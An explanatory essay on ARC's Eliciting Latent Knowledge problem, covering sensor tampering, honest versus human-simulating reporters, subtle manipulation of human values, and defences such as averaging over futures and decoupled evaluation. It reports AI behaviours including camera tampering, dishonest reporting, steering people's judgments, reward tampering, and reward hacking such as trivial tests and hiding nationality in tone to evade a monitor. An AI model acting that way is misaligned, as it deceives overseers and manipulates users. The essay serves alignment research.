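# Eliciting latent knowledge and the subtle manipulation of human judgment

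## What narrow elicitation can reveal and what it leaves out

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that its human overseers cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, named the problem in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is mainly about sensor tampering, in which an AI makes cameras and other instruments show a good outcome that did not happen. An appendix covers a harder case, subtle manipulation. In this case the instruments work and the people are alive and well, but someone has changed their later judgments or values in a way they cannot recognise as manipulation, either before or after.

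### The diamond vault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond with many sensors and machines. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the machines well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI works them. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge examples of forecast footage, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then looks through many action sequences for the one whose forecast footage the second model predicts people will judge best.

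Nothing in that loop depends on the diamond itself. A plan that stops the thief produces footage of a diamond on its pedestal, but so does a plan that swaps in a fake or feeds the camera a false picture, and nothing in the search favors the first plan over the others. Extra cameras or an inspector who walks in to look would make such tricks harder. But Christiano and colleagues count the inspector as one more sensor, because in the worst case the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself. They also think it is bad to have to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

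Their alternative starts from the fact that the predictor must already hold the missing information in some form. It correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show, so its computation must take the hacking into account somewhere. They add a reporter, an extra part that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything that happens, and hope it will keep answering honestly in cases people cannot follow.

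Two very different reporters would pass this training. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes them by modeling both the predictor and the humans as reasoning with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The human's might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". A direct translator looks up the diamond's position in the predictor's variables and converts it to the matching human value. A human simulator uses far less of the predictor. It takes only the opening footage, the actions and the forecast footage, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

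Where people can check the answer, what a person would conclude matches what happened, so the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers and have the same training error. Their answers differ only when the footage deceives people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with two worlds that have identical footage, only one of which has the diamond on its pedestal. The human simulator reports a diamond in both worlds, while the direct translator reports one only where it is present. Nobody watching the footage can correctly label the world without the diamond, so it cannot serve as an ordinary training example. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator copies them and scores better than the direct translator.

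ARC invited solutions in early 2022, received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. It had a further counterexample for each main family of ideas. One family rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answers for two worlds that look the same. A dishonest reporter can still earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the footage.

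Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a theorem about the difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. It concerns a variable that the developers cannot observe. An honest agent reports the variable's most probable value given what the agent observes, according to its own model of the world. An "evaluation simulator", their general version of the human simulator, reports the most probable value given what the evaluator observes. If the evaluator never errs in training but would err somewhere outside it, a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may produce the simulator. If the evaluator does err in training, and in a pattern that an agent can learn, every fully capable agent is the simulator.

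The theorem covers methods that depend only on an agent's behaviour. It leaves open methods that examine an agent's internal workings or favour some kinds of computation over others, and ARC had put most of its hopes in these. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and AI describe the world with the same variables, so they don't address the mismatch that ARC thought hardest to deal with. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to change what a language model learns about its graders by training it under oversight of varying quality, in the hope that, once deployed, it will answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. Subtle manipulation is a problem even if one of these efforts succeeds, so from here on we can assume that ARC has a working direct translator.

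### Questions with plain answers

ARC asks that translator only for honest answers to questions that people already understand, where the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew what was going on. This is called narrow elicitation. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake, that is clearly robbery. It is less clear what to call it when a thief replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years, and ARC would not hold a doubtful answer there against the translator. In the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, Cotra explained that people need to understand only the outcome, a missing diamond, and not the technology that removed it, however obscure.

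Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough for safety, because people can put off the hard questions. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to grow wiser, their later selves can decide what a good future contains. For now, the AI only has to answer questions such as whether people are alive and healthy, which have clear answers in a world that is going well. Once it becomes debatable whether somebody is alive or healthy, they argue, something has already gone wrong. The argument depends heavily on people's later selves having formed their opinions in a way their earlier selves could accept, which keeping people healthy does not guarantee.

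Narrow elicitation should expose a false causal history. Someone who sees forecast footage of contented people would naturally assume that the AI met their needs, they went on with their lives, and a working camera recorded it. But the footage might not come from the camera at all, or the camera might be pointed at a video. The people in it might be robots, or actors trained to look happy. They might even be the original people, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In all these cases, the scene could have looked like almost anything, and it looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way.

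The paper's example of a chair shows how modest the requirement is. A chair at 7:06 looks like the one that was there at 7:05. An AI that describes the world in terms of physical fields may not use the idea of "the same chair", yet it can distinguish a chair that nobody touched from a replacement that somebody chose for its likeness. If the chair was replaced, the AI need not describe the swap. It may attribute the likeness to chance or to something beyond the questioner's understanding, but it must not say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it.

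Christiano later rebuilt the approach around this point in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The question is whether the diamond appears on camera for the "normal reason", which is that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. Between two frames, a thief might replace the diamond with a replica that is correct to the last atom. The picture would stay the same, but now because of what the thief did. ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an "explanation", and the practical evidence so far is mixed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) tested a range of detectors on models trained to behave differently under certain conditions. Some detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

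### Bob's random number and Bob's capital city

The limits of narrow elicitation are clearest in two cases that Christiano and colleagues use to mark them. In the first, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10. He says "7" rather than another number because tiny machines in his brain altered the electrical field in a neuron. If Alice asks the reporter why he said 7, "randomness" is an acceptable answer. She has no theory of where a random number comes from and does not expect one. For her, the word already covers a good deal of neural chemistry that she doesn't understand, and Christiano and colleagues treat the machines the same way.

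Now Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". This time she has a theory that he knows the answer and is inclined to give it honestly. Her theory refers to a real mechanism in Bob's brain for recalling facts, even if nobody can say how it works. Suppose someone has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that computes the answer and makes his neurons produce it. A reporter that reported that Bob answered "Paris" because he learned it in school would then have failed, because that statement is plainly false and is about something Alice understands.

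Bob has machines in his brain in both cases, but the cases differ in whether Alice already had an explanation of what he said, which the machines would displace. Under the narrow standard, "chance" would be an acceptable answer about both Paris and the 7. Alice would be alarmed to hear it about Paris, because people do not name capital cities by chance, but she would hear the same answer about the 7 if nobody had touched Bob's brain.

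| What happened | Acceptable answer to "Why did he say that?" | What Alice can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Bob picks 7 unaided | Chance | Nothing unusual |
| Machines tip him towards 7 | Chance | Nothing unusual |
| Bob recalls "Paris" | He knows it | Nothing unusual |
| A machine produces "Paris" | Chance, or something beyond her understanding | The usual explanation is false |

A 7 matters little, but people attribute to chance many things that shape their lives, such as which remark they remember or what mood they were in when they made a decision. An agent that could predict the effects of such things could use them to steer people.

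### When a clever plan passes for noise

Narrow elicitation separates the causal history that people understand from everything else, which includes both harmless noise and clever plans that work for reasons people do not understand. It does not distinguish the noise from the plans. It would still reveal that everyone had died, even if the picture looked cheerful. But among people who really are safe, it cannot identify those whose values someone has been manipulating.

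The more exotic of ARC's two examples is a virus that slightly alters a person's behaviour, with few observable effects in the short term, but eventually changes her values completely. From a forecast of herself a day from now, she can establish that she has eaten and that nobody has shot her. The footage is genuine and she is the same woman. She could ask whether she has a virus, but people carry plenty of harmless ones. She needs to know what this one will do to her values, through a process for which she has no concepts. A virus that simply took over her speech would be like the machine that says "Paris". This one is closer to the machines behind the 7, because it tips choices that might have gone either way, and the effects add up over the years.

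An everyday example is a skilled persuader who talks someone into a position she wouldn't really endorse, or influences her feelings so that she later reaches different conclusions. The mechanism may not be hidden. The camera can record the whole conversation, so an honest reporter would have no off-screen event to add. She would want to know whether this was an influence she would reject, but narrow elicitation covers only plain questions about the outside world.

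In the discussion under ARC's announcement, Xu raised a case that falls between the two problems. He imagined someone replacing a person with a copy who makes subtly different moral judgments, for reasons people do not understand, and no test people could run would distinguish the copy from the original. An honest reporter should catch this, because the answer to "Is that the person who was here yesterday?" is plainly no. If the original person's moral judgment gradually changed in the same way, the answer would be yes and there would be no swap to report, even though the later judgments would be just as foreign to the earlier self.

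ARC therefore concludes that narrow elicitation does not reveal subtle manipulation. Even a perfect direct translator could answer every narrow question truthfully while the manipulation went ahead, so the problem differs from that of a human simulator, which dishonestly confirms what a hacked camera shows. Christiano and colleagues accept that an attacker, or the AI itself, could use this gap to bring about long-term changes that people would be unhappy with. This is awkward for their wider plan, which leaves the hard questions to people's later selves, because a manipulator would want to change those later selves.

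The direct remedy would be ambitious elicitation, in which the AI also reports whether an influence the person would reject has shaped a decision. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* doubts that its methods could achieve this. It instead proposes comparing many possible futures that look equally good in advance, without asking the AI about manipulation. Its reasoning is that subtle manipulation is rare unless someone chooses their actions very carefully to produce it.

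## ARC's proposal to average over futures that look equally good

ARC proposes comparing futures to fix a problem in its wider plan, which leaves the hard questions to people's later selves. One such question is how good an action's distant consequences would be. People today may lack the concepts to judge this, as in Christiano and colleagues' example of deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally. The plan therefore needs a way to connect what someone can judge now to what those later selves will conclude.

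### A chain of delegates

The general approach is called indirect normativity, a term that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Indirect normativity* (2022) defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, such as by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Christiano had worked out one version in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Christiano did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but thought it was the first precise goal that an AI could pursue without restrictions and without obviously terrible consequences. ARC's 2021 version relies on people who might exist in the near future, and narrow elicitation supplies the facts about them.

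Suppose Alice's AI is deciding whether to lock her door tonight. Each choice leads to a slightly different Alice tomorrow, and today's Alice must choose which one she would rather have as her delegate, the person whose judgment she agrees to rely on. The AI forecasts both futures, and she asks the reporter what happened to each Alice. If one missed a meal and the other ate, she will probably pick the one who ate. She is judging one day in the life of someone very like herself, not the long-run consequences of either choice, so she needs only the plain facts that narrow elicitation provides.

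Tomorrow's Alice then chooses a delegate for the day after. She does not exist yet, so the AI predicts whom she would choose, given the same set of possible worlds and the same freedom to question the reporter. That delegate chooses another, and so on for a long time. Later delegates have had longer to learn, and eventually they have opinions about the far future that today's Alice could not form. The AI takes the action today that it predicts the last delegate will like best. In a fuller version, each delegate would also make choices about the world itself, so that these choices and the choice of delegates are refined together.

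Alice usually picks a later version of herself because she trusts people who resemble her. She can pick someone else if she is about to die or thinks another person is wiser, and she can even pick a machine. Two AI systems could help her choose by debating which candidate deserves her trust, each supporting its case with the reporter's answers. Since the future is uncertain, she is choosing a range of possible delegates, each with a probability, and someone has to decide how to combine their verdicts. Christiano and colleagues think this problem is hard but solvable.

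Small errors at each link could add up and lead the chain to a bad outcome. ARC replies that human life already works this way. People make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and any hope that they will end up wiser depends on the same "bucket brigade". If later people cannot work out what a good future contains, even with all the tools they will have built, then nobody can. This argument implies that the chain is about as trustworthy as ordinary human growth, and ARC admits that it is not clear where that growth leads.

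Under ARC's plan, the AI has to keep people safe, gather money, resources and freedom of action that will be useful whatever distant delegates decide, and let those delegates direct how these are used. It does not have to foresee what they will want. ARC assumes that an AI can do this while competing with others that have no such duties. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) sets out the underlying idea that for any strategy by which an unaligned AI could gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. Commenting on the post, Wei Dai replied that this was better seen as a goal to work towards than as a fact. People might be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. ARC's plan also assumes that people are content for AI systems to do only the basics while they make up their minds.

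Each delegate chooses the next, so someone who subtly changes Alice's values in the first week influences the choice of every delegate after her. ARC has a separate safeguard, decoupled evaluation, against an AI that makes people easy to please so that they will approve of its work. It proposes averaging over futures to address the broader problem of someone steering the conclusion.

### One advertisement in a thousand

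Many things could happen to Alice this afternoon that she would consider equally acceptable. Subtle manipulation is rare unless someone selects for it, so if someone steers her to a conclusion, it should differ from the one she would have reached after nearly any of the other events. Alice can use this difference without understanding what changed her mind.

In ARC's example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who only wants more paperclips in the world. Five years later she concludes that paperclips are wonderful and spends her time making them. She can look back and find nothing wrong with how she reached her view. If the AI defers to her judgment, a world full of paperclips counts as a great success. The AI then has no reason to warn her about the advertisement and some reason to help the marketer.

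Before Alice watched the marketer's advertisement, she could have seen many others, and she had no strong preference among them. She would have been equally willing to delegate to any of the later selves they led to. Almost all of those later selves think the paperclip world is bad. Only the Alice who saw the marketer's choice disagrees. If the AI averages over all of them, it can conclude that she ended up doing something she probably would not like, without anyone having to identify the manipulation or even establish that there was any.

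Some numbers show how large the effect can be. They are an illustration made for this text and do not come from ARC. Suppose that 1,000 advertisements look alike to Alice in advance. After 999 of them she would score a paperclip world at -100, and after the remaining one she would score it at +100. The marketer shows her that one. Deferring to the actual viewer gives +100. Averaging over all the possible viewers gives:

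(999 × -100 + 1 × 100) ÷ 1,000 = -99.8

More generally, if a share *p* of the possible viewers approve, the average is 200*p* - 100. This is positive only when more than half approve, so the method amounts to a majority vote among the people Alice might have become. The marketer controls which advertisement she sees but cannot change how the other 999 would have affected her.

The vote is only this safe if no single voter's score can dominate the average. If the marketer's advertisement led Alice to score the paperclip world at +100,000, the average would be +0.1, and her score would have outweighed those of 999 sensible people. Capping scores or using the median would prevent this. This is one reason the method of combining verdicts, which ARC leaves open, affects whether the defence works.

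The average must also leave out futures that Alice would reject in advance. Christiano used food as an example in the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's announcement. Very few of the arrangements of atoms that Alice could put in her mouth are meals, but the AI should not treat eating as a suspicious exception, because she specifically wants food. The comparison covers only the things she is indifferent about. Those may include good arguments if she has no settled view about which arguments she wants to hear, and this is a separate objection to the proposal.

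ARC's account of delegation already contains a simpler form of the idea. Christiano and colleagues note that Alice might prefer to delegate to a range of people rather than to her favourite if she suspects "adverse selection", meaning that the person she ranks highest is unusually likely to choose badly. An advertisement that a paperclip enthusiast has picked out of 1,000 is a clear example.

### A second manipulator in reserve

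Now suppose the marketer has an ally who also wants paperclips and who steps in whenever the advertisement fails. The ally persuades the 999 viewers whom the advertisement would have left unaffected. All 1,000 then score the paperclip world at +100, so the average is also +100. Averaging no longer reveals any disagreement, because every viewer has been manipulated.

A commenter on ARC's announcement raised a related worry that, in most possible worlds, the unaligned AIs might agree to adopt a weighted average of their goals. Most of the advertisements Alice could have seen would then promote the same merged goal, and the averaging defence would give the AIs another reason to merge their goals. Christiano answered that the problem could arise without such an agreement. If the comparison varies only one AI's decision, two AIs are enough to cause it, because whenever one fails the other succeeds.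 He hoped to vary all the agents' decisions at once. He did not know whether that was realistic, but he expected it either to fail in ordinary cases or to work even when the AIs merge their goals.

To see why varying everything helps, suppose in the same invented example that the ally also has 1,000 innocent-looking actions, one of which would win Alice over. If the AI changes only the advertisement, the ally responds to each change and always finds the action that works. If the AI varies both choices independently, there are a million combinations, and at least one of the two manipulators succeeds in only 1,999 of them. The average is then about -99.6, nearly as low as it was with a single manipulator. If each manipulator has one chance in a thousand, it would take 693 of them to make the average positive. This depends on the AI treating their choices as independent. The problem returns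 if the AI changes one agent's choice and lets the others respond as they really would.

Christiano then added a correction, because he and the commenter had been thinking of different counterfactuals. The commenter had imagined varying the values of the AI that reaches Alice, so that it wants paperclips in some worlds and something else in others. Under that comparison a merger would get round the defence, since every AI would want the same thing. Christiano meant to keep one AI's values fixed and compare the advertisement it chose with the others it had considered. The AI rejected those others because they would not make Alice love paperclips, and this remains true however many other AIs share its goal. The commenter accepted this and marked the objection as resting on a misunderstanding. The correction does not affect the case of the ally, because that case keeps both manipulators' values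 fixed.

### When the rare condition is the healthy one

Averaging treats an unusual conclusion as suspicious, but sometimes people need unusual conditions to think clearly. Christiano and colleagues give a hypothetical case against their own method, in which humans need a particular mixture of air at a particular pressure. With a slightly different mixture they have no obvious problem, but over the years they go mad, so gradually that an outside observer never sees anything clearly wrong. An AI that compares many mixtures will find the normal one exceptional, because in most of the others people end up deranged.

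The same arithmetic applies if 990 of 1,000 mixtures slowly derange people, who then score a bad world at +100. In the other ten, people stay sane and score it at -100, so the average is +98. An AI that relied on this average would treat the deranged verdict as the proper outcome of human reflection and dismiss the sane one as a fluke. It could not distinguish this case from the paperclip case by the verdicts alone, because in both a rare condition leads to a rare conclusion. In the paperclip case a manipulator selected that condition, whereas here sound thinking depended on it.

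ARC's remedy is to use the average by default but let a good argument override it. One such argument is that a certain situation is the most likely to turn out well because it most resembles the environment in which humans have always lived. The AI would follow a general rule that people and groups should, where possible, keep living in the kinds of conditions they are adapted to, and that any unavoidable new conditions should be as close as possible to familiar ones. It could apply this rule without knowing why strange air harms the mind. In that example, the rule would exclude most of the 990 mixtures before any averaging. It would make little difference in the paperclip case, where one advertisement is about as familiar as another.

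A simpler rule would be to trust whatever would happen if the AI did nothing. This would give the right answer about air, but ARC rejects the rule because other people can manipulate humans even when the AI does nothing. Alice would still watch the marketer's advertisement, and the rule would protect that advertisement when the defence is supposed to catch it. Similarity to the past is harder for an attacker to arrange, since nobody can now change the conditions in which humans evolved.

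The remedy is most convincing for things like air, where the human past sets a clear standard. It gives less guidance about a society in which people talk to machines all day, because history offers only loose comparisons. ARC advises caution in such cases. The AI could shield people from some changes or agree with other AIs to introduce changes slowly. Christiano and colleagues expect fairly simple reasoning to be enough at first, because the atmosphere is not an intelligent opponent. They regard the case as a challenge that rapid technological change would pose anyway, not as an alignment problem as such. That distinction is less clear when there are attackers, who could deliberately push people into unfamiliar conditions or act entirely through familiar ones.

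### Asking what other agents could have done

The averages above all assume that someone can list the alternatives. This is fairly easy when the alternatives are the AI's own actions, because it already considers many of them and predicts what each would lead to. The marketer's advertisements are different. The AI does not choose among them, and if it is good at prediction it knows which one the marketer will pick. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that Alice will see the paperclip advertisement, and it weights each viewer by the chance that she will actually exist. The average becomes:

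0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × -100 = +98

So an ordinary forecast fails, and it fails more badly as the AI gets better at predicting the attacker. The average must give weight to advertisements that the marketer could have shown but almost certainly won't. The AI therefore needs an account of what the marketer "could have" done, separate from what it expects the marketer to do.

Christiano and colleagues say it is very unclear whether people can ask an AI such questions. The AI must in some sense be reasoning about the answers, since an agent that plans far ahead has to consider, at least implicitly, how things would go under different choices. But getting those answers out may require a further step beyond ELK. Friedl and colleagues' later formal definition of ELK also suggests this. In their definition, a question is a request for the value of one variable in the environment. "What would Alice have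 thought of paperclips if the marketer had chosen differently?" is a request for a value that the variable never took, so an AI could honestly answer every question that fits the definition without answering this one.

The difficulty arises with enemies, but also with the AI's future copies and with the delegates. The AI's plans depend on what its future copies will do, and those copies will be weighing options of their own. A delegate may find that the AI has no way to get her food for the night, and wish it had acted differently several days earlier. The AI ought to take that wish into account before it makes the mistake, which means comparing her situation with others that she never reached. ARC knew of no other approach to alignment that needed counterfactuals for similar reasons, so it could not say whether existing philosophical work on them would help. It thought the problem might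 well remain open even after someone had solved narrow elicitation.

The defence also needs an AI that can match the attacker's ability. The marketer has to predict the long-term effects of many advertisements to find the one in 1,000 that works. An equally capable AI can make the same predictions, and will see that the others leave Alice indifferent to paperclips or hostile to a world full of them. An AI that doesn't know attackers exist cannot protect her. ARC thinks the most likely case is in between, where the AI knows an attacker is present and roughly what it is trying to do, but cannot work out the particular actions it considered.

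Chess is a rough analogy. A spectator can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without foreseeing any of the moves. They can also predict that the beginner would have had a chance if the grandmaster had moved at random. ARC hopes that an AI's general knowledge of attackers will work the same way, so that whatever lets it predict that Alice will come to love paperclips also lets it predict that she would not have if nobody had been selecting what she saw. Christiano and colleagues call this plausible but far from certain.

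## Whether present or later judgment should guide the AI

The marketer with the paperclip advertisement is an outsider, but Alice's own AI could have a reason to do the same thing. Under ARC's plan, it gathers money and influence for later people and chooses the actions it predicts will please them most. Christiano and colleagues warn that making money in a competitive economy is hard, and it may be much easier to turn future people into the kind who are delighted with whatever they get.

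### Judging a world from outside it

Christiano and colleagues' remedy is decoupled evaluation, in which the person who judges a possible future must not be living in it. Suppose one plan would leave Alice well off and another would leave her poor but blissfully content. If each future Alice rates her own world, the second plan may win. Having a delegate from a different future rate both worlds stops the contented Alice's opinion of her life from determining the score. The delegate learns about the two worlds by asking the present AI what it predicts, just as the vault's owner does with forecast footage. However, the delegate may have different preferences from anyone in the world she is judging. Christiano and colleagues count this among several serious complications, but think the basic idea can probably work.

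The idea comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when the reward signal is wrong in some situations. In one example, water from the shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, so the robot gets the highest possible reward just for standing there. An ordinary learner observes a situation's reward only while in that situation, so it never gets evidence that the shower's reward is wrong. The paper proves that if any pattern of errors is possible, every agent's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

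They then let the agent receive readings about situations other than its present one, which makes it "decoupled". Suppose there are two situations, A and B, each worth either 0 or 1, and at most one gives false readings. If an ordinary agent reads 0 in A and 1 in B, either reading could be false, so three of the four possible combinations remain open. A decoupled agent gets a reading for both situations in each one. If it reads "A is 0, B is 1" both times, that must be true, because otherwise both situations would be giving false readings. More generally, if at most *q* situations give false readings, the agent can learn the true value of anything it can observe from more than 2*q* situations by taking a majority vote.

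ARC's vote among the people Alice might have become also works only if the corrupted voters are a minority. Everitt and colleagues thought this was a natural assumption for faulty sensors, which go wrong in particular places, but they expected mistaken or irrational human judges to need different assumptions.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) open *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* with a case closer to Alice's, in which a personal assistant regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and may learn to make the user's preferences easier to satisfy. In their method, the agent picks two actions independently. It carries out one, asks its supervisor about the other, and learns only from that answer.

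To see why this helps, suppose the supervisor gives useful work 5 points and pressing a certain button 1 point, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives that turn. An agent that asks about the action it has just taken receives 11 points for the button and 5 for work, so it learns to press the button. If it instead asks about an independently chosen action, the extra 10 points are added equally often to scores for work and for the button, so work keeps its 4-point lead on average. In a simulated 3D environment, decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did their task well, while standard agents tampered.

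The proof assumes that tampering shifts every score by the same amount. But an advertisement that makes Alice love paperclips would raise only her scores for paperclip plans, so asking her about an independently chosen action would no longer cancel the effect. The proof also assumes that the supervisor knows the environment well enough to approve the right actions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering fall outside their model.

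### How foresight turns back into hindsight

Jonathan Uesato, that paper's first author, argued in 2022 that much of the safety of ARC's plan comes from having people judge actions in advance. In foresight evaluation, people judge an action by its predicted results before anyone takes it, while in hindsight evaluation they judge it afterwards, from inside the world it produced. ARC's basic design mixes the two, because the predictor learns from actual outcomes but people compare predicted outcomes before the AI acts.

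If developers changed only the timing, so that people judged a future after it happened, the AI would learn to produce futures whose inhabitants approve of them, including the paperclip future. A perfect direct translator would not prevent this, because their praise is sincere. Someone who sees the same future in advance can say that she does not want to spend her life making paperclips.

Uesato's second point was that foresight can turn back into hindsight even if the rules stay the same. The paperclip future is easy to reject because it is so obviously odd. A real future might have new technologies, ideologies and social norms, and an evaluator might not know whether its people are content because life is good or because someone has changed what they want. The evaluator might be tempted to rank such futures by how happy the people seem. That would still be judging in advance, but it would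 leave the decision to the people in those futures.

The same thing can happen through the evidence that the evaluator sees. The predictor might forecast raw footage of people's lives or, at the other extreme, only the text of a report that some future person will write about how things are going. An evaluator who sees only the report can do little except agree with it, and adding footage of its author reading it aloud would not help. Decoupling protects the standard by which people judge. Narrow elicitation protects the evidence, but only if that evidence is so basic that nobody can falsify it without doing something blatant.

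Uesato concluded that present evaluators need to understand unfamiliar worlds much better than they could unaided. AI might help them through debate, or through amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with many AI assistants working on parts of it. Future people could instead judge futures other than their own. This keeps the evaluation decoupled, but those futures may be just as strange to them. A more cautious design would predict only a few well-defined outcomes and otherwise rely on people, with AI help, to understand why an action is good. Uesato did not expect this to work indefinitely, but thought it had a good chance of staying competitive well into the period when AI transforms society.

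### Trusting one year at a time

Christiano agreed with most of this. He accepted that simply deferring to future people's judgment of how good things are would bring back the problem of manipulation, and that the paperclip example is very unrealistic, because people in 2022 could not judge a realistic future at all. ARC's internal name for the bad outcome was "flourishing-prime", since it would be so hard to distinguish from flourishing.

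Christiano disagreed about how difficult the judgments need to be. Someone in 2022 might be unable to tell whether a person in 2030 was doing well, and he would not ask them to. He would ask someone in 2029, after relying on someone in 2028 to establish that 2029 was going well. As in the chain of delegates, each judgment would be an ordinary one about the near future. Human reasoning would not have to improve as fast as AI, because AI would defend people while they took their time. Christiano found this process a bit scary but no worse than ordinary life, and he was not very confident that people would do it well.

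Short steps help more with unfamiliar changes than with subtle ones. The person in 2028 will probably understand most of what she sees in 2029. But values can drift a long way without looking wrong in any single year, as they do with ARC's virus. A year is a short step only if the world changes slowly, so the plan needs AI that can keep change slow even if rivals want it faster.

To deal with subtle influences, Christiano had in mind something like a whitelist, with people deciding which influences they wanted to be open to instead of trying to judge in advance whether each action was manipulative. Nobody would then need to work out what the marketer's advertisement does to Alice, because she never asked for it. Social interactions are harder to whitelist. Christiano credited Wei Dai with the point that people's views develop partly through competition with one another, which may make it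 hard to separate the influences they want from manipulation with the help of AI advisers.

### Evaluators who prefer their own world

In a separate exchange about the chain of delegates, Christiano described a problem that decoupling does not solve. If the AI predicts that a later Alice will ask for something it cannot provide, it should change its plans now. Ideally, she only says what she wants next, without having to judge her own world or knowing that her disappointment will lead the AI to bring about a different future.

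It may be impossible to keep her unaware. She could grow wiser and realise that the AI made a mistake years earlier. If she reports it, the AI will avoid the mistake and the future that contains her will never happen. She might prefer to exist, and so claim to be happy with what the AI has done.

Christiano saw a wider risk that people would look for signs that a possible future was theirs and then favour it. Some of the people who exist because of a mistake would defend it, so the AI could not use their judgment to undo it. The AI would also lose its reason to gather resources for them. Christiano doubted that anyone could restore that reason without giving up the decoupling that removes the incentive to manipulate. He did not know how to solve the problem, and thought many other proposals had it in a worse form, including any version of decoupled reinforcement learning in which overseers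 rate their own world far above the alternatives.

The person Christiano was talking to had suggested putting a copy of the last delegate in a virtual environment and asking the copy what Alice should do today. But the copy would know it was not living in the real world. Christiano wanted delegates very similar to the people who will actually exist, because the AI could predict them more easily and they would be less likely to behave strangely. Such delegates would also have homes and children, which would give them more reason to protect the future they live in.

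### Two experiments with early and late feedback

Two papers from January 2025 tested early and late feedback on language models, and they seem to recommend opposite things. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue for feedback given in hindsight. They trained chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see all the details of the three products.

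The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for good ratings. If customers rate a chatbot at the end of the conversation, it earns higher ratings by raising false hopes. One test with simulated customers measured their true utility on a scale where buying a product without the required feature counts as -1, buying nothing as 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product as 1. In one run, the average rating was 0.97 on a scale from -1 to 1, while true utility fell to -0.71. In an alternative method, a model simulates the purchase and its outcome before the customer gives a rating. This lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model did the simulating.

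Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the shopping chatbots in ten scenarios, with half of them assigned to each version:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

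The two groups were about equally satisfied until they learned whether their purchases met the requirement.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue for foresight. They study reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want, and in particular hacks that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the immediate reward plus the rewards expected later. Their method drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful the action will be:

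- Ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

An action that sets up a later hack then gets no reward from that hack, even if the overseer would never have noticed it.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, so its code earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. A model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

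In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model given ordinary training encoded the nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did not do this, and its decisions were about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality.

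Farquhar and colleagues ran a variation on the loan experiment that bears most directly on Uesato's argument. Instead of asking a language model whether the rewritten application looked good, they gave the application to another model, which was no longer learning, and based their approval of the rewrite on how good that model's loan decision turned out to be. The hidden signals came back because the model that rewrote the applications learned to sway the decision through its tone.

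These results conflict less than they appear to. Hindsight helped the shoppers because it showed them whether the television had 8K resolution, a plain fact that the chatbot could not alter. In the loan experiment, the outcome depended on a decision-maker that the first model could influence, so judging by outcomes rewarded that influence. Alice is more like this decision-maker than like the shoppers, because the future she is asked to approve depends partly on how the AI affects her judgment. Farquhar and colleagues say that Liang and colleagues address sycophancy, a one-step hack that MONA cannot prevent. They think it safer to use advance approval and deal with one-step hacks by other means.

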